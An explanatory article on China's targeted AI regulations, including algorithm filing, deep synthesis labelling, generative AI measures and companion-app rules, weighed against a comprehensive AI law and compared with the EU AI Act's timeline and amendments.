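# China's layered AI rules as an alternative to one comprehensive AI law

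## What is the choice between layered rules and a single AI law?

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate instruments, each aimed at one technology or use. The alternative is a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute that sets general principles, duties, regulators and liability for AI as a whole. Supporters of the incremental approach argue that China should keep adding targeted rules as problems appear and should not pass a comprehensive law, at least for now. As of December 2026, China has no such law, though official plans now call for comprehensive legislation.

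China's existing AI rules date from 2021, when regulators turned to the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds and short-video apps. Rules on deep synthesis came next. Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. Rules on generative AI services and on labels for AI-generated content followed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on all of these rules. In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law.

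On 4 November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Two days later, the National People's Congress Standing Committee (NPCSC), which passes most Chinese laws between the yearly sessions of the full legislature, ended a session by passing several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The only AI-related vote reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

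The legal rank of the texts matters more in this dispute than their number. A Chinese agency can write a rule in months, but the rule's rank limits the duties and fines it may contain. A statute has almost no such limits, but enough people must first agree on it.

### The ranks of Chinese legal instruments

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines who may issue each kind of legal instrument and which one prevails in a conflict. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) specifies which penalties each kind of instrument may create.

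Laws rank below only the constitution and are passed by the full legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), or its Standing Committee (NPCSC). Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves certain matters for laws, including crimes and their punishment, penalties that restrict personal freedom, the basic civil system, taxation and the litigation system. A law may create any administrative penalty. The NPCSC normally votes on a bill after three readings and publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment. It may vote after two readings if the various sides broadly agree. One reading is enough in an emergency, or if the sides agree and the bill is narrow or only amends an existing law.

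Most of the time it takes to pass a Chinese law comes before the first reading. The law against cross-border corruption had its first reading in late August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and passed on 6 November, a little over ten weeks later. The Cybersecurity Law amendment was before the NPCSC for an equally short time, in September and October 2025. But its first public consultation was in 2022, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, so the 14-article amendment took about three years.

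The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. These regulations carry out a law or cover matters within the cabinet's own constitutional powers. They may create any penalty short of restricting personal freedom. The legislature can also authorise the State Council to regulate part of a matter reserved to law before a law is passed, though never crime, personal freedom or the judicial system. Such an authorisation normally lasts no more than five years. Once the regulation has been tested in practice and conditions are ripe, the legislature is supposed to replace it with a law. Where a law calls for a supporting regulation, Article 66 of the Legislation Law gives the responsible body one year from the day the law takes effect to issue it, unless that law sets a different limit. Before a regulation is issued, ministries draft it, the public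 can comment in most cases, and the State Council's legislative office reviews it.

Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules through orders signed by the head of the agency. When a subject falls under several agencies, they must either issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation, which is why most Chinese AI rules carry several agencies' names. The main limit on departmental rules is Article 91, under which they may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, add to their obligations, or expand the issuing agency's own powers unless they have a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

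Departmental rules are also tightly limited in the penalties they can set. If a law or administrative regulation already penalises some conduct, a departmental rule may only fill in details within those bounds. If neither exists, the rule may set warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the penalty law, caps these fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation affects people's life and health or financial security and has done harm, and anything higher needs the State Council's approval. An agency that wants to keep such a fine long term, and thinks it belongs in higher-ranking legislation, has to ask for a law or an administrative regulation. Fines of this size matter little to a large technology company, so a departmental rule has real force mainly where it can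 apply a statute's heavier penalties.

A lower normative document ranks below a departmental rule. It is a notice, opinion or set of measures that an agency issues without the formalities of a rule. It may explain and specify existing duties, but it may not create penalties. Under the State Council's notice, any penalty in such a document is void.

Agencies can produce these rules quickly. The CAC and three other bodies published draft labelling measures in September 2024 and the final version about six months later, in March 2025, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Measures on ethics review of AI projects took about as long, going from a draft in August 2025 to entry into force in March 2026.

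Provinces can pass local regulations through their people's congresses, as can cities within narrower limits. These regulations may create penalties, except for restricting personal freedom or revoking business licences. Provinces may legislate first on most subjects that national law has not yet covered, but any clause that contradicts a later national law or administrative regulation becomes void. A city's regulation also needs approval from its province, which must give it within four months if the text does not conflict with higher-ranking legislation. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state-run news magazine Liaowang, presents the current wave of local AI legislation as exploratory work for future national rules. Neither a local regulation nor a departmental rule automatically overrides the other. When the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council may choose the local regulation;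 if it prefers the departmental rule, the NPCSC decides.

National standards are technical specifications that sit alongside this hierarchy. The Standardization Administration of China issues them, including 27 related to AI in 2025 alone. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes two kinds. Mandatory standards (GB) bind companies, while recommended standards (GB/T) do not, though regulators often consult them when judging compliance. One mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets out how to label AI-generated content. It was published on 28 February 2025 and took effect on 1 September, the same day as the labelling measures. A standard of this kind supplies the technical detail of a duty, but other rules set the penalties.

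### Where the five AI instruments stand

China regulates AI mainly through five instruments. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes a system that grew step by step, from policy guidance in 2021 to binding departmental rules from the CAC. Most of the dates below for the three older instruments come from *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The date of the statutory amendment comes from Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), which the NPC carries on its website.

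| Instrument | Issuer | Rank | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | CAC with other agencies | Departmental rule | December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC with other agencies | Departmental rule | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Interim measures for generative AI services | CAC with other agencies | Departmental rule | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
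| Labelling measures for AI-generated content | CAC with three other agencies | Lower normative document (inferred from its form) | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | NPCSC | Law | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

The labelling measures probably rank below departmental rules, although Chinese agencies use the title "measures" for both. A departmental rule must be issued under an order signed by the head of the agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) is a numbered notice to the four agencies' regional offices, with no such order. The penalty clause also suggests a lower rank, because it creates no sanction and refers violations to existing laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. The measures also build on labelling duties that the deep synthesis provisions had already imposed, as one would expect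 of a document that cannot add much on its own authority. The notice does not state its rank, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

None of the five is an administrative regulation. China's main AI rules come from the ministries or the legislature, and none come from the State Council, which could impose much heavier penalties than the CAC can on its own. The agencies rely on statutes for heavier penalties instead. IAPP lists business suspension, loss of permits and even criminal liability among the possible consequences of breaking the labelling rules. A notice cannot create any of these, so they have to come from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

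This is also why the 2025 amendment matters to the incremental approach. Its Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in the article but regards it as a statutory basis for later AI rules. Such a basis helps an agency impose new obligations, given Article 91 of the Legislation Law, but Article 20 is so general that how much it authorises is debatable.

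### "Small, fast, nimble" legislation

Chinese officials call this method *xiao kuai ling*, or "small, fast, nimble" legislation. It means short, narrow rules or amendments that lawmakers pass quickly to fix one problem. A related term, "small incision", stresses the narrowness of the subject.

China also uses the method outside AI and in higher-ranking laws and regulations. Ji (2026), in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, reported a May 2026 press conference at which Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, credited both models with a faster legislative response. Wu's examples were a revision of the Food Safety Law and State Council regulations on supplies for cruise ships, foreign-related intellectual property disputes and international shipping. Legislative procedure also favours small bills, because narrow bills and amendments with broad agreement can be put to a vote after one reading.

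One can use the method and still support a general law. At the same press conference, Wu promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, put the two in sequence in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), with small, fast, nimble legislation going first, special rules making breakthroughs, and systematic improvement following. On that account, the targeted rules are an early stage in building a larger system. Supporters of the incremental approach have to go further and argue that this stage should continue for some time.

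### Three options under discussion

If China continues with targeted rules, agencies would keep regulating new uses one by one, as they did with AI companion services in July 2026, and the legislature would keep adding AI clauses to existing statutes where the agencies need a firmer legal basis. For instance, the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the NPCSC in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the 2025 amendment as a strategic shift from a stalled single law to a more flexible framework. In that article, Zhang Yanlai, the director of a law firm in Zhejiang, argued that adding clauses to existing laws made more sense because a comprehensive law was not ready.

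A standalone AI law would put common definitions, duties and liability into one statute, and could use the full range of penalties. No official draft is public, but Legal 500 describes two written by academics. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, separate obligations for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and licences for high-risk activities. The other, from scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, proposes duties graded by risk, closer control of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. A standalone law could keep the existing targeted rules as implementing detail.

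The remaining option is a Digital Code, a single codification of the law on matters such as networks, data and personal information, with AI as one part. Its main advantage would be consistency, because an AI service usually raises questions of data, privacy and online content at once. China has recent experience with codification. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) records an Environmental Code as already passed and describes codification as a way to integrate, revise and improve existing law, but it includes no digital code. A Digital Code would probably be the slowest of the three routes. AI would also be awkward to include, because most of China's AI rules rank below law and the drafters would first have to decide which of them to raise to that rank.

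## What do the five instruments require, and how do they build on one another?

The CAC built most of its later AI rules from parts of earlier ones. The 2021 algorithm provisions created a filing system, and three later rules refer companies to it. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions list the services that need a visible label, and the 2025 labelling measures still use that list. A company therefore has to read several texts together to find out what it must do.

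### The 2021 algorithm recommendation provisions

These provisions apply to companies that use algorithms to supply information online in mainland China. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated them in full as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 covers personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering, the dispatching of work and algorithms that generate content, so the provisions applied to generative AI before chatbots became popular.

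The provisions' prohibitions suggest which problems regulators had in mind, though the text mentions no incident that prompted them. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending (Article 8), or use algorithms to fake likes or manipulate search rankings (Article 14). Regulators also wanted to influence what algorithms promote, so Article 11 requires companies to fill front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows with content that fits "mainstream value orientations".

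Article 17 requires a company to let users either opt out of targeting based on their personal characteristics or switch recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags the company uses to profile them. Article 21 prohibits unreasonable differences in prices or other terms based on a consumer's preferences and buying habits. The word "unreasonable" probably allows ordinary promotions, such as a discount for new customers.

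Article 20 protects people who get their work through a platform. Delivery riders are an obvious example, though the article does not name them. The platform must protect workers' pay and rest, and must set up proper algorithms for allocating orders and calculating pay, working time and rewards. The article sets no maximum hours or minimum pay.

The penalties are uneven. A company that fails to file its algorithm or to let users switch off recommendations faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious (Article 31). For unfair pricing and the treatment of workers, Article 32 only refers regulators to other laws and rules, such as those on consumer protection or labour, so the strength of these two protections depends on those rules.

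### How filing and security assessment work

Algorithm filing applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" (Article 24). The regulations do not define these terms. According to Pi and colleagues, the duty in practice covers all AI services open to the public.

A company files through a CAC website, where it describes the service and the algorithm and attaches a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. The CAC provides seven report templates for different types of algorithm. The template for ranking, for example, deals with manipulation and users' choices, while the ones for generative AI put more weight on national security and harmful output. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its site or app. The CAC publishes only basic facts,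 such as the algorithm's name and purpose, in Word documents released in batches.

Filing is formally a notification, since Article 24 gives a company ten working days after it starts a service to file. Pi and colleagues describe it as much closer to a licence, because a company that has not filed may be unable to launch, and some app stores ask for a filing number before they list an app.

Developers of large generative models face a more demanding version. They also submit lists of blocked keywords, data annotation rules and sets of test questions, and go through repeated consultations and tests with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage.

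Security assessment is a separate duty. Article 27 of the algorithm provisions requires it "according to relevant State regulations" without naming them. The CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI identified them as general provisions on internet services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The AI rules thus adopted this duty from wider internet regulation, and later rules added their own triggers for it.

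### The 2022 deep synthesis provisions

Face swapping and voice cloning had become popular before regulators had specific rules for them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), a law firm's overview, describes a thriving industry whose services the public had increasingly used for several years "without close supervision". The CAC published its first draft rules for these services in January 2022, before the algorithm provisions had taken effect.

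The final text, available in English as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), dates from 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its definition of deep synthesis included question-and-answer dialogue (Article 23), so the rule covered chatbots from the start.

Companies that offer these services must attach a technical mark to everything their users generate, without interfering with use (Article 16). They must also add a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public (Article 17). Article 17 lists the services this covers, including chat or writing tools that imitate a person, cloned voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove or hide the labels (Article 18).

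Article 14 requires a company that offers a tool for editing faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The article does not require the company to obtain the consent itself or check that the user did, though summaries often suggest a broader rule.

The provisions also cover more of the supply chain than the 2021 rule. They apply to "technical supporters", such as a firm that supplies a voice-cloning model to someone else's app. Technical supporters must keep training data secure and review their algorithms regularly. If their tools generate or edit faces or voices, they must carry out a security assessment or hire a professional body to do so (Article 15). App stores must check that the services they list have completed their assessments and filings (Article 13).

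The CAC reused the existing filing system for the deep synthesis provisions. Article 19 requires both providers and suppliers to follow the filing procedures in the algorithm provisions, according to the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The deep synthesis provisions set no fines of their own and rely on other laws and regulations for penalties (Article 22).

### The 2023 interim measures for generative AI

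The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. ChatGPT had by then set off a boom in investment and public use, as Ye reported for Reuters in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (2023). The final text, available in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), followed three months later and was considerably milder than the draft, available in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

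| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are accurate and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and diversity (Art. 7) |
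| Security assessment | Every provider, before offering a service to the public (Art. 6) | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Users' identity | Real identity required (Art. 9) | No such article |
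| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None of its own (Art. 21) |

The changes to accuracy and training data matter most to developers. No company could guarantee that a language model's output was always true, but companies can show that they have taken steps to reduce errors.

Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. This text no longer includes the real-name requirement, but Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions still imposes it on many of the same services. The narrower wording on security assessments makes little difference if officials treat nearly every public AI service as able to influence opinion.

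Under Article 2, the measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exempts a bank that uses a model only to summarise its own documents and a laboratory testing an unreleased model. Once a company opens its service to the public, however, Article 7 applies to how it trained the model. The company must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground to use personal information. Inspectors can ask it to explain where the data came from and how its staff labelled them (Article 19).

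The CAC kept strict rules on content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate prohibited material, such as incitement to subversion or separatism (Article 4). They also bear responsibility as producers of the content (Article 9), so a chatbot company cannot blame an illegal answer solely on the user.

Article 12 of the generative AI measures refers to the deep synthesis provisions for labeling, and Article 17 refers to the algorithm provisions for filing. By 2025, generative AI made up nearly 88% of the entries in a register that the CAC had first set up for recommendation algorithms.

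### The 2025 labelling measures

The earlier labelling duties gave little detail on what a label should look like or what should happen once a file left the app that made it. The CAC said it was concerned about the spread of false information, according to Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*. Article 2 of the labelling measures defines the companies covered by reference to the three earlier rules, as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) shows.

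Users can see or hear an explicit label. Article 4 requires one for the services listed in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions and specifies where it goes. For instance, a video needs one on its opening screen or near the player, while a chatbot can display a notice in the chat window. An implicit label, stored in the file's metadata, records that the content is synthetic, which provider made it and a reference number for the item (Article 5). Under the accompanying mandatory standard, an explicit label can be the letters "AI" in text or superscript, or a spoken or rhythmic signal, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

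The main addition is a duty on platforms that distribute content, such as social media and video sites. Under Article 6, a platform must check the metadata of what users upload and then mark it according to the evidence:

- If the metadata contain an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no implicit label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform says that it may be.
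- If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so others can trace where the file has been. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label (Article 10). If someone strips the metadata and posts the file without a declaration, the platform must rely on its detection tools to identify the content as AI-generated.

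As an exception, a provider may give a user content without an explicit label if the user asks for it, the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months (Article 9). The measures also add to the older procedures by requiring companies to include labelling materials when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment (Article 12).

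### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The 2025 amendment has the least detail on AI of the five instruments. In *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a full translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, "the state" is the subject of every sentence in Article 20. Most of the article promises support for research, training data, computing power and the use of AI in cybersecurity. In its only regulatory passage, the state "improves AI ethical norms; strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision".

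That passage gives public authorities a task but names no agency, deadline or procedure, and it places no duty on companies. The article's position in the law supports this reading, since it is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, while the duties of network operators come in later chapters. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025) therefore overstates the change by calling it "a regulatory framework" for AI.

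Other parts of the law affect AI companies more directly. Network operators, whether or not they use AI, must keep certain logs for at least six months (Article 23) and verify the identity of users who publish information (Article 26). The amendment also raised fines for cybersecurity violations, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes. Because the generative AI measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, an AI provider could face those higher fines if it also breaches one of the law's general duties.

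### The 2026 measures on human-like AI

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. Companion apps had spread quickly in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the authorities saw risks, including emotional dependency and psychological harm, that existing rules did not fully address. The new measures add to the earlier rules without replacing any of them.

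The final measures on human-like AI deliberately cover only continuous emotional interaction and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, among others (Article 2). The draft had covered almost any human-like AI with an emotional side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which translates the final text. Dong and Wang, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), an article in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, find that the measures need clearer definitions and do not make it clear enough whom they bind. This could matter, for example, for a general chatbot that some people use as a friend.

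The strictest rule bars providers from offering minors virtual relatives or partners, and requires a guardian's consent before they offer other human-like services to children under 14 (Article 14). If any user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). The agencies dropped a draft requirement that a human take over the conversation in extreme cases. After two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users to watch their time (Article 18). They must also let users leave without trying to keep them talking (Article 19).

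The filing and security assessment procedures from earlier instruments apply here too, with more detail. Providers file under the 2021 algorithm provisions, and regulators check the filings every year (Article 26). Providers must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Article 22). They submit the assessment report to the provincial CAC office. Fines reach 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health (Article 30), which are the normal ceilings for a departmental rule.

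By April 2026 the CAC had also drafted rules on digital virtual humans, which would cover AI characters that have a visual form. Duan, Wang, Hong and Zhu, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describe the draft in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026).

### An example: one companion app

Suppose a company launches an app that lets users chat with an AI companion, clone a voice for it, and share posts in a feed that the app ranks for each reader. Each of the rules applies to some part of the app.

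| Instrument | Chat | Voice cloning | Ranked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions (2021) | Filing as a generative algorithm | Filing as a generative algorithm | Filing, option to switch off personalisation, no manipulated rankings |
| Deep synthesis provisions (2022) | Label on human-like dialogue | Prompt to obtain consent, security assessment of the tool, label | No rule on ranking |
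| Generative AI measures (2023) | Training data, content rules, security assessment | Training data, content rules, security assessment | No rule on ranking |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Notice in the chat window or text | Explicit label and metadata | Checking and marking of AI-generated posts |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | General security duties | General security duties | General security duties, identity checks for people who post |
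| Human-like AI measures (2026) | Protection of minors, crisis response, time reminders, security assessment | Same duties where the companion uses the voice | No rule on ranking |

Filing is the easiest overlap to manage because four of these rules use the same register. The company would probably still make at least two filings, since ranking and generation have different self-assessment templates. If it developed its own large model, it would also have to go through the more demanding procedure for that model.

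The requirements for security assessments overlap less. The same four rules require one, but for different reasons: the app's influence on public opinion, its voice-cloning tool, or its emotional interaction with users. None of the four states that an assessment under one rule satisfies the others. A company could presumably prepare much of the material once, but would need to check it against each rule and send the companion service's assessment to the provincial CAC office.

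The labelling duties add up when a user generates a voice clip in an app and then posts it in the app's feed. When the clip is generated, the app adds an explicit label and metadata. When the user posts it, they must declare it as AI-generated. The app, now acting as a platform, must then read the metadata it wrote, put a notice next to the post and add a second set of information to the file.

The later rules can also prohibit something that an earlier one allows. If a 16-year-old uses an app to clone a grandmother's voice with her consent, this satisfies the consent rule in the deep synthesis provisions. But if the app then uses that voice for a companion that plays the grandmother, it offers a minor a virtual relative, which the 2026 measures forbid even with her consent.

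## Are targeted rules faster, more precise and easier to correct?

Three Chinese scholars argued for targeted rules in 2026. Zhang Linghan (2026), who directs an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, describes China's rules in *Progressive AI regulation* as problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative. Regulators respond to visible harms, such as the misuse of people's identities, rather than trying to anticipate hypothetical risks. They focus on how companies use a technology, and each new rule builds on earlier ones.

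Yao Xu, secretary-general of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, opposes a comprehensive "super-law" in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview the university published in May. Yao argues that the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to become clear, and that AI changes so quickly that a hurried law would soon fall behind. Yao prefers "moving fast in small steps" by quickly adjusting existing rules, but would still borrow the EU's idea of grading AI systems by risk.

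In the July interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng defends targeted rules mainly for their precision. He says industries use AI so differently that rules for each field can fit the problem more closely, while a law that tried to cover everything would end up as vague principles. Zhang and Zhi both expect a fuller AI law eventually, so they defend targeted rules as the right method for now.

### Speed

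China had binding rules for services like ChatGPT in force less than nine months after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The EU took two years and eight months, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Stage | China's generative AI measures | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| First official draft | April 2023 | 2021, with no chapter on these models |
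| Final text published | July 2023 (7 months after ChatGPT) | July 2024 (19 months) |
| Duties apply | August 2023 (8 months) | August 2025 (32 months) |
| Regulator can enforce them | August 2023 (8 months) | August 2026 (44 months) |

The EU's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will take even longer. Standalone high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, and those built into regulated products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act will therefore take full effect about seven years after the European Commission proposed it.

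Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. China's standard for AI labels, by contrast, was ready before the labelling measures. This supports the advocates' argument, since a label is far easier to specify than adequate risk management for every high-risk use.

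China's speed seems to come mostly from the low rank of its AI rules, and much less from their narrow subjects. The CAC and its partner agencies could issue the generative AI measures without a vote, while the AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. A Chinese statute is a fairer comparison with the AI Act than a ministry rule is. The 14-article amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took about three years, roughly as long as the 113-article AI Act took from proposal to publication.

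Supporters could reply that they recommend low-ranking rules precisely because these give people some protection while legislators are still arguing. China, for example, has required visible labels on potentially misleading synthetic content since January 2023. The EU's labelling duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and some providers of older systems had until December to add machine-readable marks. The CAC has also continued to move quickly. It published its draft measures on human-like AI on 27 December 2025, and the final version took effect less than seven months later.

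This faster route limits the penalties regulators can impose. If no law or administrative regulation provides a penalty for a violation of the generative AI measures, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the company, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service, but they cannot fine it.

### Precision

Targeted rules are most precise when a problem has one recognisable form. The 2021 provisions on platform work, for example, name order allocation and pay. A general AI law would more likely contain a broad duty of fairness, and platforms and courts would have to work out what that duty meant for a courier.

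Targeted rules suit general-purpose models less well. One model can write an essay, imitate a voice and act as a companion, and a company may add new uses after launch. Zhang acknowledges that generative AI underlies many services and that its risks may arise unpredictably across them.

The categories overlap partly because regulators defined each one on a different basis. The 2021 rule classifies services by what an algorithm does, the 2022 rule by the technique that produces the content, and the 2026 rule on human-like AI by the relationship with the user. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists short-video services under both the algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions. The draft rules on digital virtual humans would add a category based on appearance. The CAC's consultation on them closed on 6 May 2026 (Digital Policy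 Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, 2026).

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, raise another difficulty. Most duties in the generative AI and labelling rules concern what a model may generate, what data it learned from and how viewers can recognise its output. An agent that pays the wrong person or deletes a company's files may produce no illegal content. Its provider might still have to file the service with regulators, but labelling its output would not prevent the mistake.

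The CAC has dealt with part of the overlap by separating models from the applications built on them. The provider of a generative AI service files it with the national CAC. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file can instead complete a simpler registration with the local CAC office. Regulators do not have to re-examine the model for every app that uses it.

Businesses still complain of duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and a heavy burden on small firms, according to scholars who spoke to Caixin in October 2026 about an academic draft of an AI law. This evidence is second-hand and includes no figures, but the complaints are plausible because a single companion app can need overlapping security assessments.

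Small firms probably suffer most, because a company with one product must learn the same procedures as a company with thirty. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the organisations in China's algorithm register had filed only one algorithm, which they take as a sign that most of these organisations are small.

The CAC has recognised a similar problem in data protection. On 3 April 2026 it published a draft that would simplify the duties of small organisations that handle personal data. Han Kun's list of that month's new regulations shows that the CAC published the draft on digital virtual humans on the same day. That draft would give some small firms another rule to follow.

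A single statute could state in one place which assessment counts for which purpose, but it would not necessarily be less burdensome. The EU had to ease its AI Act requirements for certain categories of business in 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

### Correction

Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says legislators should identify a problem, revise the rule, apply it and then revise it again. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, Li says this cycle includes making, amending, repealing and interpreting rules.

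China's AI regulators have mostly added rules, and the CAC does not appear to have formally revised or repealed any of its four main AI instruments. The generative AI measures are still called "interim" more than three years after they took effect, and the CAC still cited them as the basis for filings in November 2026. Zhang interprets "interim" as a sign that regulators are open to change, but the CAC does not seem to have published a review of how the measures have worked. Yao, who supports the approach, suggested in May that the filing method might need reform after nearly 800 models had gone through it.

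Regulators have made corrections in less formal ways. After consulting on drafts, they softened the generative AI measures and narrowed the human-like AI measures. They also used the 2025 labelling measures to fill gaps in the 2022 rule. The simpler registration route for apps is another correction, but companies cannot learn about it from the generative AI measures, because Article 17 mentions only security assessment and filing.

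Supporters also claim that a large statute is much harder to correct. In an interview published by Fudan University on 7 May 2026, Yao calls the EU's law a cautionary example and predicts that adjusting it will be "extremely difficult". *Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on the Omnibus that same day, less than six months after the Commission had proposed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. The whole process took about eight months, which shows that a statute can be changed.

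How much the EU changed is more open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, added prohibitions and made some procedures easier. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has only delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. If Raposo is right, Yao's warning applies to the Act's basic design, which the EU left intact, but not to its deadlines. Someone who thinks the design is sound would not consider it a failure to leave it alone.

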